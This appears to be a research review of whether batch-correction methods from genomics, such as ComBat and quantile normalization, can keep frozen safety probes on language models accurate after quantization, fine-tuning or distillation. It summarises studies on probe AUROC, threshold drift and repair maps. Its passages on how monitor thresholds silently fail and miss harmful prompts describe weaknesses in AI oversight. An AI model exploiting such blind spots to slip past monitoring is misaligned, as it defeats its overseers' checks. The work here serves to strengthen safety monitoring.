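Pooling across features is the main attraction of ComBat for small laboratories, but it matters little here. With 2,000 texts in place of the 20 samples in the worked example, the estimated shift would be 0.997 instead of 0.79, which is almost the raw value. Biologists have to work with fewer samples. Carré and colleagues use a minimum of five per batch, and *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging* found that the estimated effect of age was reliable only above about 162 participants. Running a thousand more texts through a language model takes very little compute.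 Pooling also assumes that the shifts follow a common distribution, which may not hold in language models because a few of their coordinates have very large values. CovBat would probably need many thousands of texts for 4,096 coordinates, since in simulations with 25 people per site and 48 or more features it sometimes made the sites easier to tell apart.

Covariates are also unnecessary when both models are given the same texts, since the batches then have identical content. Adding the label "harmful" as a covariate could make the correction worse. Suppose an update triples a coordinate on which the classes differed by 2, so that they now differ by 6. With equal numbers of texts from each model, ComBat would fit a common difference of 4 and treat the rest as noise. Jodoin and colleagues describe this problem for age. Rescaling the whole coordinate without the label brings the difference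 back to 2.

For a single probe, correcting the means amounts to estimating the difference between the average scores on the two models. A constant shift like this can repair the old threshold but cannot improve the AUROC within the new model.

An evaluation that mixes the models can hide this. In the earlier example, where an update adds 5 to every score, the AUROC is 0.92 on either model alone but only 0.71 on a test set drawn equally from both, because the new model's benign prompts usually outscore the old model's harmful ones. Removing the shift raises the mixed-set AUROC to 0.92, although the probe separates harmful from benign prompts no better than before on either model.

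When a model update lowers a probe's AUROC by stretching some coordinates more than others, correcting the spreads can restore it. Neither correcting the means nor correcting the spreads can generally undo a rotation.

Literature searches found no test of ComBat for transferring probes between language models. The nearest measured result comes from re-centring frozen probes on compressed models. This is in effect ComBat with a reference batch, except that it corrects only the means and does no pooling. Zhang and colleagues offer a mean-only option for gene data and recommend it when the batches do not differ in spread. In a bladder cancer dataset where the spreads did not differ, full ComBat overcorrected the spread of two batches that had only four and five samples.

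### Feature j has to be the same thing in every batch

ComBat compares gene 700 in one batch with gene 700 in another, which makes sense because it is the same gene. Voxel 700 in one raw brain scan may not match voxel 700 in another, because heads differ in size and position. Researchers therefore warp each scan to a common template before running ComBat, so that voxel 700 is roughly the same place in every brain.

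A model and its fine-tuned successor may roughly meet the condition, because fine-tuning starts from the old weights. An engineer can check by running the same texts through both models and correlating coordinate 700 in one with coordinate 700 in the other. The squared correlation is the share of the new coordinate's variance that shifting and rescaling the old one can explain. A correlation of 0.95 leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained, and 0.5 leaves 75%.

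Separately trained model families don't meet the condition, but ComBat will still run if their activations have the same width, and the result could be misleading. Every coordinate would have the right mean and spread, and a feature-by-feature comparison like those in the myeloma and newborn studies would show no remaining batch effect. But the transferred probe would probably perform close to chance, because the coordinates still wouldn't correspond. Correlating the coordinates would reveal the problem without any labels.

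### ComBat on neural-network embeddings

Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, tested ComBat on the internal vectors of BrainLM and SwiFT. These are not language models but transformers trained on recordings of brain activity, and each turns a person's scan into one vector, called an embedding. The scanners varied but the networks stayed fixed, so within each network a given coordinate was the same feature for every scan. Coordinates may not match in this way after a change of language model.

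The largest set of results comes from ADHD-200, a collection of scans of 760 young people at nine sites. Tao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict either the site or an ADHD diagnosis from the embeddings. They used two linear classifiers (linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression) and a nonlinear support vector machine.

| Network and classifier | Site accuracy, before → after ComBat | Diagnosis accuracy, before → after ComBat |
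|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, linear discriminant | 94% → 29% | 67% → 66% |
| BrainLM, logistic regression | 94% → 27% | 65% → 65% |
| BrainLM, nonlinear | 90% → 64% | 68% → 68% |
| SwiFT, linear discriminant | 89% → 25% | 71% → 61% |
| SwiFT, logistic regression | 89% → 31% | 70% → 60% |
| SwiFT, nonlinear | 85% → 52% | 68% → 66% |

The largest site supplied 28% of the participants, so always guessing that site would do about as well as the linear classifiers did after ComBat. This is expected, because linear classifiers rely mainly on differences between means, which ComBat corrects. The nonlinear classifier still identified the site more than half the time, presumably from differences in the correlations between features or the shapes of their distributions, which ComBat does not remove.

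Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis accuracy as essentially unaffected. That is true of BrainLM, but its accuracy was only slightly better than that of always answering "no ADHD", which would be correct for about 64% of the participants. With SwiFT, both linear classifiers lost ten percentage points and ended up below that baseline.

ComBat may have removed a real sign of ADHD from SwiFT's embeddings, but part of the drop may also come from the loss of a shortcut. Two of the nine sites contributed no patients, so a classifier that recognized those sites could get their diagnoses right without detecting anything about ADHD. A separate experiment with SwiFT's embeddings shows how strong such a shortcut can be. Diagnosis accuracy was 61% when two sites each contributed both controls and patients, and 100% when all the controls came from one site and all the patients from the other.

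## Quantile normalization: making distributions match

ComBat matches each feature's mean and spread but can leave differences in the shape of the distribution. Quantile normalization matches the whole distribution. *A comparison of normalization methods for high density oligonucleotide array data* (Bolstad, Irizarry and colleagues, 2003) described it for microarrays. The chips' manufacturer scaled every chip to the same average, which did not work well because readings from two chips often followed a curve when plotted against each other, and a single scaling factor cannot straighten a curve.

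### The algorithm

Each chip is one sample, a long list of readings for different genes.

1. Sort each sample's readings from lowest to highest.
2. Average the lowest readings of all the samples, then the second-lowest, and so on.
3. Replace each sorted reading with the average for its rank.
4. Put each sample back in its original order.

Two samples of three genes might have the values (2, 4, 6) and (3, 9, 6). Sorted, they are (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9), so the averages at each rank are 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The first sample becomes (2.5, 5, 7.5) and the second becomes (2.5, 7.5, 5). Both now contain the same three values and differ only in their order.

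As a formula, the new value is

x′ = F⁻¹(G(x))

where G(x) is the share of the sample's readings at or below x, and F⁻¹ finds the value at that same share of the target distribution. In the second sample, two of the three readings are at or below 6, so the 6 becomes the second of the three target values, 5.

In one test, Bolstad and colleagues used 27 chips with 11 RNA fragments added in known, varying concentrations. In the raw data, the typical reading for the other genes also rose by about 3% with every doubling of those concentrations, because of how the laboratory had produced the chips. Quantile normalization removed almost all of this false trend.

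The method has a weakness at the extremes. If the same reading is the highest on every chip, it gets the same value on every chip, and any real differences in it disappear. Bolstad and colleagues did not find this a problem in practice, because they combined several readings for each gene.

They also preferred an average of all chips as the target, because adjusting every chip to match a single one can go wrong if that one is unusual. When they tried each of six chips as the baseline for a different, curve-fitting method, two of the six produced more bias than no normalization. For a frozen probe, as with ComBat, the obvious target is the old model's distribution.

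### When the distributions should differ

Quantile normalization assumes that all samples would have the same distribution if nothing had gone wrong in the measurement. This is reasonable when only a few genes differ between groups. Hicks and Irizarry (2015) warn in their *quantro* paper that when the assumption is false, the method can erase real global changes and create differences in genes that did not change.

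A small example shows both errors. Three genes have expression levels of (2, 5, 4) in untreated cells. A drug doubles the first and third levels but does not affect the second, so the treated cells have levels of (4, 5, 8). Quantile normalization changes the untreated levels to (3, 6.5, 4.5) and the treated levels to (3, 4.5, 6.5). The first gene's doubling is no longer visible, and the unaffected second gene appears to fall by almost a third.

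Lovén, Orlando and colleagues (2012), in *Revisiting Global Gene Expression Analysis*, described a real case of this kind involving c-Myc, a protein that regulates many genes and is often abnormally active in cancer. In their data, cells with high c-Myc contained two to three times as much RNA as cells with low c-Myc. But laboratories usually put the same total amount of RNA on every chip, so the high c-Myc sample comes from fewer cells. Xu and Zhang (2016), in *The Influence of the Global Gene Expression Shift on Downstream Analyses*, explain that if the RNA per cell exactly doubles, a gene whose activity per cell also doubles looks unchanged, and a gene whose activity stays the same looks half as active.

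Loading equal amounts of RNA therefore makes the same kind of assumption as quantile normalization, and it removes much of the global rise before any software runs. Lovén and colleagues recovered the rise by adding synthetic RNA in proportion to the number of cells. When Xu and Zhang reanalysed the data with this correction, many genes that had seemed to become less active turned out to have become more active. The dataset had only two samples of each kind, and the effect may often be smaller. *Replication Study* repeated a related 2012 experiment that had found a 1.29-fold rise in total RNA. It found a 1.43-fold rise with one batch of serum and a statistically insignificant 1.14-fold rise with another.

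Classification accuracy does not reliably show whether such a shift has occurred. Xu and Zhang doubled the readings of one group, usually the cancer samples, in 20 datasets and trained new classifiers to recognize cancer. Accuracy did not fall and sometimes improved, but the classifiers often selected very different genes.

### Testing and relaxing the assumption

The quantro test checks the assumption before normalization. It compares the differences between the groups' average distributions with the variation among samples within each group, and gets a p-value by shuffling the group labels. It found no global difference between lung immune cells from smokers, nonsmokers and people with asthma (p = 0.56), but a clear one between brain and liver tissue (p = 0.004).

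Hicks and Irizarry also simulated a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 sites on DNA. They compared always using quantile normalization with using it only when quantro found no global difference. When 1% of the sites truly differed between groups, each approach produced 873 false discoveries. When 10% differed, always normalizing produced 6,583 and testing first produced 4,887. However, quantro cannot distinguish global differences caused by biology from those caused by the measurement process. It also misses changes like the one in the c-Myc data if the laboratory has already equalized the amount of RNA.

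Smooth quantile normalization, or qsmooth, is a compromise for data in which groups may really differ. At each rank, the target is

w × (average over all samples) + (1 − w) × (average over the sample's own group)

The weight w is close to 1 where the groups are similar and close to 0 where they differ a lot. If the overall average at some rank is 10, the group's average is 14 and w is 0.25, the target is 13. This allows liver samples to keep a different distribution from brain samples. qsmooth can still create false patterns. *Adjustment of spurious correlations in co-expression measurements from RNA-Sequencing data* applied it to a large collection of human tissues and found correlations between genes that are active only in different tissues.

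A simpler option is to split the samples by class and normalize each class separately. Zhao, Wong and Goh (2020) compared five strategies in *How to do quantile normalization correctly for gene expression data analyses* and found that this one performed well at both removing batch effects and selecting the right genes.

Both remedies require knowing which group each sample belongs to. A cancer study has diagnoses, but a safety monitor can't sort prompts into harmful and harmless before normalizing them, because the probe is supposed to do that sorting. Running the same texts through both models avoids the problem, because the mix of harmful and harmless texts is then identical.

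### Three ways to apply it to a language model

An engineer could apply quantile normalization to the values within one activation, the values of one coordinate across many texts, or the probe's final scores. The effects described here are derived arithmetically because there are no published tests to draw on.

The first way copies the biological method most literally, treating each text as a chip and each coordinate as a gene. Every activation then has the same 4,096 values in a different order. This makes sense on a microarray because a chip may be too bright or too dim overall. But the normalization step in most language models already removes differences in overall size while preserving the proportions between coordinates. Quantile normalization would discard those proportions.

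The few very large coordinates in language models make this worse. Suppose there are three coordinates, the third is usually very large, and the target values are 1, 2 and 300. The activations (1, 2, 250) and (1, 2, 350) both become (1, 2, 300), so any information in the size of the third coordinate is lost. Bolstad and colleagues described this weakness at the extremes, but here there are no multiple readings per gene to soften it. If the third coordinate happens to be small for some text, as in (1, 3, 2), the result is (1, 300, 2). An ordinary coordinate is now 100 times too large and will probably dominate the probe's score.

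The second way matches each coordinate separately. For coordinate 700, the engineer collects its values over a few thousand texts in both models, then replaces each new value with the old value of the same rank. If the coordinate is normally distributed in both models, this gives the same shift and rescaling as ComBat without pooling. Matching ranks can also undo nonlinear changes. Suppose a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an update cubes it, so that 1 stays 1, 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. Matching the mean and spread would turn 1, 8 and 27 into about 0.26, 2.1 and 7.0, while matching ranks recovers 1, 2 and 3, given enough texts.

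Quantile normalization requires a whole curve for every coordinate instead of two numbers. The engineer can no longer fold the correction into the probe's weights, and the curve is unreliable for values outside the range seen in the reference texts.

Like ComBat, quantile normalization adjusts each coordinate separately, so it can't undo a rotation. It can even miss a change in a single coordinate. If an update reverses the sign of a coordinate whose distribution is symmetric around zero, the old and new distributions are identical and quantile normalization changes nothing, but the coordinate now contributes to the probe's score with the wrong sign. Comparing the two models text by text would reveal the reversal as a correlation of −1, but quantile normalization sorts the values without tracking which text produced each one.

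The third way matches only the probe's scores and leaves the activations unchanged. It replaces each score on the new model with the old-model score of the same rank among the reference texts. This preserves the order of the scores (apart from possible ties), so it cannot improve the AUROC, but it can make the old threshold usable again. If an update triples every score in the running example and then adds 5, the threshold of 1 flags 91% of benign prompts instead of 16%. Rank matching converts a new score of 8 back into 1, which restores the original rates. Moving the threshold to 8 would do the same.

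The choice of reference texts matters when the update has also damaged the ranking. After the 30° rotation, with the benign mean still at the origin, matching scores on benign texts alone keeps the false-alarm rate at 16%, and the probe catches 77% of harmful prompts. Matching on an equal mix of benign and harmful texts keeps the total share of flagged texts at 50%. The probe then catches 81% of harmful prompts, but the false-alarm rate rises to 19%. Matching on texts known to be benign is therefore better for controlling false alarms.

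Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate takes many such texts. With 2,000 benign texts and a target of 1%, the threshold depends on the 20 highest scores, and the true rate will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. With a target of 0.1%, the threshold depends on only the two highest scores. Getting the true rate to within about a tenth of that target takes around 100,000 texts.

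Those texts should also stay fixed. Matching the scores to each week's live traffic would repeat the c-Myc mistake, because the probe would flag the same share of requests every week, even if attacks tripled.

### Matching distributions to steer a model

The closest method in use comes from steering and relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible in total. For a single coordinate and the usual measures of movement, such as squared distance, the best map is F⁻¹(G(x)), where G and F are the cumulative distribution functions of the original and target values. This is also the formula for quantile normalization.

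*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas et al., 2024) uses this idea to make a model's text less toxic. The method collects activations for toxic and non-toxic sentences and fits a separate map for each coordinate, from the toxic distribution to the non-toxic one. Storing a full curve for every coordinate would be impractical, so each map is a straight line fitted to the sorted toxic and non-toxic values. For example, if the toxic values are 3, 1 and 2 and the non-toxic values are 5, 8 and 2, the sorted lists are (1, 2, 3) and (2, 5, 8), and the line is 3x − 1. When the two distributions have the same shape, the line gives the same result as matching the mean and spread.

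Changing one layer alters what later layers receive, so they fitted the maps one layer at a time, with the earlier maps already in place. They tested Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.56%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 1.8 percentage points. Shifting only the mean reduced the toxic share to 0.54%, so this result does not show any benefit from matching more than the mean.

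A follow-up paper, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), introduced a method called LinEAS. Like the earlier method, it gives each coordinate a straight-line map, but it trains the maps in all layers together to reduce the squared gaps between the sorted lists. With only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS cut toxic continuations on Gemma2-2B from 4.00% to 0.73%, while the earlier method reached 1.60% with the same sentences. On DeepSeek-7B, however, the two performed about equally well.

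Neither paper tests transfer between models. The researchers fitted separate maps for each model, from its activations on one kind of text to its activations on another. An engineer could use the same method to map a new model's activations to an old model's by running both on the same texts. This would be a linear version of matching each coordinate separately, with the same limits.

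## Frozen probes after quantization, fine-tuning and distillation

Coordinate-by-coordinate corrections can undo a shift or a stretch but not a rotation, so how much they help old probes depends on how ordinary updates change a model's activations. Duan's experiment provides the broadest evidence, covering most of the routine changes a company might make to a model after release.

### Twelve updates to two models

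Duan used the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and trained probes for four properties:

- harmfulness: whether a prompt from a collection called WildGuardMix is a harmful request;
- privacy: whether a text contains personal information;
- high stakes: whether a synthetic text, written from a template, describes a high-stakes situation;
- refusal-compliance: whether an XSTest prompt is really unsafe or only resembles an unsafe one.

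The last probe's name is slightly misleading, because it is trained to predict XSTest's labels, not whether the model refuses. Duan trained each probe at six layers, five times per layer on different subsets of the training texts. Every probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt, with the model's chat formatting applied.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA add-ons, trained for general instruction following, safety and removing personal information. Three more were the same add-ons merged into the weights, and the last was a QLoRA add-on trained for safety. Duan calls each combination of model, property, update, layer and training subset a cell. Three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells.

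| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
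| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The result depends little on the choice of 0.05 as the cutoff. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantization cells count as large drops, while more than 35% do for every kind of fine-tuning. Duan argues that this is because quantization methods aim to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning aims to change it. Merging an add-on into the weights made no difference, so the damage comes from the training and not from how the result is served.

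The number of cells makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from four training runs on each of two models, because the merged add-ons are copies. However, Duan retrained the safety add-on with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

The frequency of large drops depended as much on the property being probed as on the update. Across all twelve updates, 57% of privacy cells had a large drop, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance. Only 16 of the 768 large drops came from quantization, so the rates for fine-tuning alone are higher, at least 82% for privacy and at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

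Part of this gap arises because the AUROC scale is compressed near 1. The refusal-compliance probes started at a median of 0.993 and the privacy probes at 0.848. From those starting points, a fall of 0.05 means losing 35% of the separation between the classes for refusal-compliance, but only 19% for privacy. The privacy probes were still more fragile, since their median fall of 0.089 corresponds to losing about 31% of the separation, against about 8% for refusal-compliance. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, which the model may encode along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model specifically to handle personal information differently.

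A small drop in AUROC can correspond to a larger practical loss. The median harmfulness probe's AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points.

Duan also tried to predict the damage from facts available before testing the updated model, such as the layer, the kind of update and the geometry of the old activations. When the predictor ranked cells from a type of update left out of its training data, its rank correlation with the actual changes was 0.72, against 0.58 for the best table of averages. For a model left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, a small advantage that gives a weak basis for predicting what will happen to a third model.

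### Repairing a probe without labels

The information usually survived the update. In 42 cells where Duan refitted the probe using labelled data from the updated model, the new probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A linear classifier could still detect the property, but it needed a different direction from the old probe's.

This suggested an easier repair that needs no labels. A map is fitted on pairs of activations that the old and updated models produce for the same texts. Duan's map is a matrix A that brings each new activation close to the old model's activation before the frozen probe is applied. The map depends on the model, update and layer but not on the property being probed, so one map can repair several probes.

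Duan tested the repair on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe had not degraded enough to need it, and the map repaired the other 111. A repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70, which is a fairly low standard. But the privacy probes, which had degraded the most, recovered almost completely. They had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the best repairs brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, close to the 0.855 they scored on the original model.

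Duan ran two controls to check that any benefit from the map came from fitting it to correctly paired activations. One replaced the map with a random rotation. The other shuffled the pairs before fitting, so that the new activation of one text was matched to the old activation of another. Both made the probes perform much worse than using no map.

The shuffled control doesn't show that a method like ComBat, which uses only the two models' distributions, would fail. Shuffling leaves those distributions intact and destroys only the correspondence between texts. If Duan fitted the map by least squares, then with shuffled pairs the new activation carries no information about the old one, and the best prediction is roughly the same vector for every text, which would ruin any probe. ComBat matches means and spreads and doesn't try to predict individual activations, so it would not fail in this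 way.

The map is written only as A, and Shire and Kim point out in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that Duan's paper does not give the fitting method. The random-rotation control is some evidence for a Procrustes map, which allows only rotation and reflection, but it would also be a reasonable control for a general matrix. If a rotation alone repaired 111 cells, the damage was mostly rotation. A general matrix could also have undone stretching, so the repairs would then show only that a single linear map can undo most of the damage.

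### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

Tsatsos found much less damage after much heavier training. He applied the harmful-request probes from each of his four base models, unchanged, to the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from that base and the chat model that the base's own developer made from it. He also measured how far training had rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The retention figures below follow from his average AUROCs.

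| Base model (AUROC of its probe) | Successor | Rotation | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 98% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 92% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 95% |
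| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 97% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 98% |

The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. In five of the eight cases, the original probe did better on the successor than on the original model, probably because the successors separate safe and unsafe prompts more cleanly. The refitted probes support this explanation, since all eight scored higher than the original probe did on the original model.

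These are averages over eight groups of prompts, with considerable uncertainty. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that his intervals are too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training data. The agreement across four models is more convincing than the result in any single row.

The size of the rotation was a poor predictor of how much class separation the frozen probes lost. For the distilled models, the cos θ rule predicted that the probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88% to 98%, presumably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore. For the instruction-tuned models, the probes kept more than predicted in some cases and less in others.

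Tsatsos then tested whether the harm direction had rotated unusually far by building 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from every possible split of the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three came from whether a prompt begins with "How", contains a capitalised word after the first, or is longer than the median. Under distillation, the control directions rotated about as far as the harm direction, and the one for length rotated further in every model. A rotation of about 30° therefore seems normal for distillation and does not suggest that the training targeted harmfulness.

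On OR-Bench, which Tsatsos never used for training, the probes' ranking of prompts also held up after distillation, with changes in AUROC from −0.015 to +0.053, but their default threshold produced more false positives. It flagged 29% to 42% of harmful-sounding but benign prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Thresholds also failed when only the prompts changed. On the same base models, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

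Tsatsos cites an earlier paper, Shrivastava and Holtzman's *Linearly decoding refused knowledge in aligned language models* (2025), which found that linear probes trained on base models often work on the instruction-tuned versions. He also looked at models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost the same as the base models' (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models), so comparing them could not show whether a probe survives a substantial change.

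### Refusal tuning and XSTest

Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's design with XSTest, using Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tuned the models on only 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests, and averaged each result over nine runs. The frozen probes' AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.098 on the 3B model and by 0.048 to 0.081 on the 7B model.

Quantization alone lowered the probe's score by less than half a point on the 7B model, in line with Duan. On the 3B model, the score fell by 2.3 points in 8 bits and 3.6 in 4 bits, mostly at a single layer. An engineer who quantizes a small model should therefore still check the layer that the probe reads.

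They also tried probes that read relative representations (a text's angular distances to a fixed set of anchor texts) instead of the activation itself. With six layers combined, these anchored probes lost at most 1.2 points on the 7B model and 3.3 to 4.2 on the 3B model. The benefit may come at least partly from combining layers, because anchored probes that read one layer at a time lost 6.5 to 13.0 points on the 7B model, more than the standard probes did. The experiment did not include a standard probe on all six layers for comparison.

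### Why the results differ

XSTest was Duan's most stable test, yet Bakker and Louizos found substantial losses on it with the same 7B model and six layers. So the property being probed does not alone determine whether a probe survives. The most likely remaining cause of the difference is the tuning, since the two papers trained different add-ons.

Shire and Kim have direct evidence that the aim of fine-tuning affects how well a frozen threshold holds up. They trained LoRA adapters on a Mistral-7B base model with three datasets and measured how far the threshold then missed its target false-positive rate of 1%. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the rate was off by a factor of about 1.6, averaged over layers. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it was off by a factor of about 10. A second safety dataset gave an even larger error, but some of its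 conversations overlapped with the test prompts.

More training did not do more damage to the probes. With PKU-SafeRLHF, the error factor fell to about 4.6 after 100 steps, and the average benign activation was less than half as far from its original position as it had been after 25 steps. Bakker and Louizos likewise found no consistent increase between 256 and 512 examples, and Tsatsos's probes survived distillation on 800,000 examples. Perhaps a short run stops while the activations are still far from where longer training would leave them. Whatever the reason, having fine-tuned a model only a little is a weak argument for keeping an old probe.

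The studies also probed different tokens. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, which is usually part of a fixed template and comes just before the model's reply. Refusal tuning changes how replies begin, so activations at this token seem especially likely to change. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of text without chat formatting. In one of Duan's checks, covering 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 in AUROC, against 0.030 for probes that read the prompt, which supports this explanation. The lack of chat formatting also limits what Tsatsos's result means in practice, because people normally use chat models with their chat format.

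The papers also count losses differently, which contributes less to the gap between their results. Duan counts individual cells, while Tsatsos averages over groups of prompts and chooses the layer that worked best in training. With one fixed layer, the distilled Llama model lost 0.125 on one group and 0.062 on another, both large drops by Duan's standard. But choosing good layers does not explain the gap, because when Tsatsos applied mean-difference directions at every layer of every model, the worst average loss was 0.030.

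Varying the tuning data, token position and prompt format one at a time would probably settle most of this. Until someone does, the safest reading is that brief safety tuning is a bigger threat to a frozen probe than its small scale suggests.

### Shift, stretch or rotation

A pure shift cannot lower the AUROC, so something else must have caused the damage to probes found by Duan and by Bakker and Louizos. Refitting recovered nearly everything in Duan's sample, so the information was usually still there. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports an exception, in probes followed through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The score of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting with new labels raised it only to 0.792, so about half of the loss remained.

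Tsatsos's data, though collected for another purpose, help to distinguish stretching from rotation. He measured the rotations above after dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. He also divided each model's activations by its own standard deviations, which is what ComBat would do to the spreads, given enough texts. ComBat also corrects the means, but that does not affect a difference between two classes. If uneven stretching had caused the apparent rotation, the second method should have removed most of it. Instead, the four cosines rose only from 0.818–0.861 to 0.825–0.868, so ComBat would have removed less than one degree of a rotation of 30° to 35°.

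Other results suggest that the drift is not purely a rotation of the whole space either. Bakker and Louizos also ran the anchor texts through the updated model, so that the activations for both the anchors and the test prompts came from that model. A rotation preserves every angle, so if the update had only rotated the activations, the anchored probes would have lost nothing. For single-layer probes on the 7B model, the new anchors roughly halved the loss, to between 3.3 and 6.7 points. On the 3B model they helped in some cases and hurt in others. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) similarly reports that during fine-tuning, the activations for names and other entities outside the training data moved relative to one another instead of together.

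Researchers who study features rather than probes have found a similar mixture of stability and change. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested dictionaries learned from base models on the corresponding chat models. According to Tsatsos's summary, these dictionaries reconstruct the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse, and the old features remain relevant but respond to different patterns of text. The paper concludes that tracking the drift of existing features may explain fine-tuning better than searching for new ones. A probe's direction may likewise still exist in the new model but mean something slightly different, and correcting the coordinates would not reveal the change.

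Leask and Al Moubayed are more optimistic in *Probing by Analogy*. They rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of the activations of a few texts, sometimes as few as ten, without losing accuracy. A mean difference is a similar sum, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. Because the weights are attached to texts rather than coordinates, one can recompute the direction on an updated model. If the weights sum to zero, any constant that the update added to every activation cancels out, and if the update rotated the activations, the direction rotates with them. Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are unaffected by any affine change, and that in some cases simple changes of this kind partly explain why a base model's probe does badly on a fine-tuned version. Though limited, this finding fits with Duan's successful repairs.

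These checks are still needed when two models are highly similar overall. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) finds that raw activations stay closely aligned even after substantial fine-tuning. Shire and Kim compared the base models Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured a similarity of at least 0.99 at every layer, on a common index from 0 to 1, yet the false-positive rate of a frozen threshold tripled.

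### Would ComBat be enough?

A probe's threshold can become unreliable after a model change even when its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim made 18 comparisons between public models and their successors, with the threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model. In the worst case, moving from the Mistral-7B base model to its chat version raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 15.1%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. Moving from the first to the second version of the Mistral chat model instead reduced the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 74% to 37%, and the AUROC again barely changed. None of the 18 probes would have counted as damaged under Duan's standard.

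One of Shire and Kim's repairs is a closer test of ComBat than the re-centring of probes on compressed models. They re-estimated each coordinate's mean and standard deviation on the new model and left the probe's weights and threshold unchanged. This is ComBat with the old model as the reference batch, but without pooling across coordinates. They tried it on nine comparisons in which the old model was a base model. In eight of them, the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold had at least doubled. After the correction, the rate was between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target. Correcting only the means produced about three quarters of the improvement.

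The correction depended heavily on the choice of reference texts. It worked with the probe's own training prompts, half of which were harmful. With ordinary traffic, in which only 1% of prompts were harmful, it raised the false-positive rate to between 5 and 24 times the target, which was worse than no correction in eight of the nine comparisons. The earlier two-dimensional example shows why. Benign scores there average 0 and harmful scores average 2, so a balanced set of prompts averages 1. Suppose an update changes nothing, but the engineer shifts the new model's scores so that the average of a purely benign sample matches the old balanced average. Benign scores then average 1 instead of 0, and the threshold of 1 flags 50% of benign prompts instead of 16%. As with quantile normalization, using the same texts on both models avoids this mistake.

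An easier way to correct the false-positive rate is to move the threshold and leave the activations unchanged. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded. This brought the false-positive rate to within 2% of its target on average in all nine comparisons, closer than the coordinate-by-coordinate correction did.

ComBat looks much less promising for damaged rankings. Duan's series of repairs went from no correction to the paired map without trying a coordinate-by-coordinate correction, so we don't know how many of the 111 probes one would have rescued. It would have helped wherever the damage came from uneven stretching. But rescaling barely changed the rotations that Tsatsos measured, and an engineer who already has the same texts from both models can fit a paired map from them.

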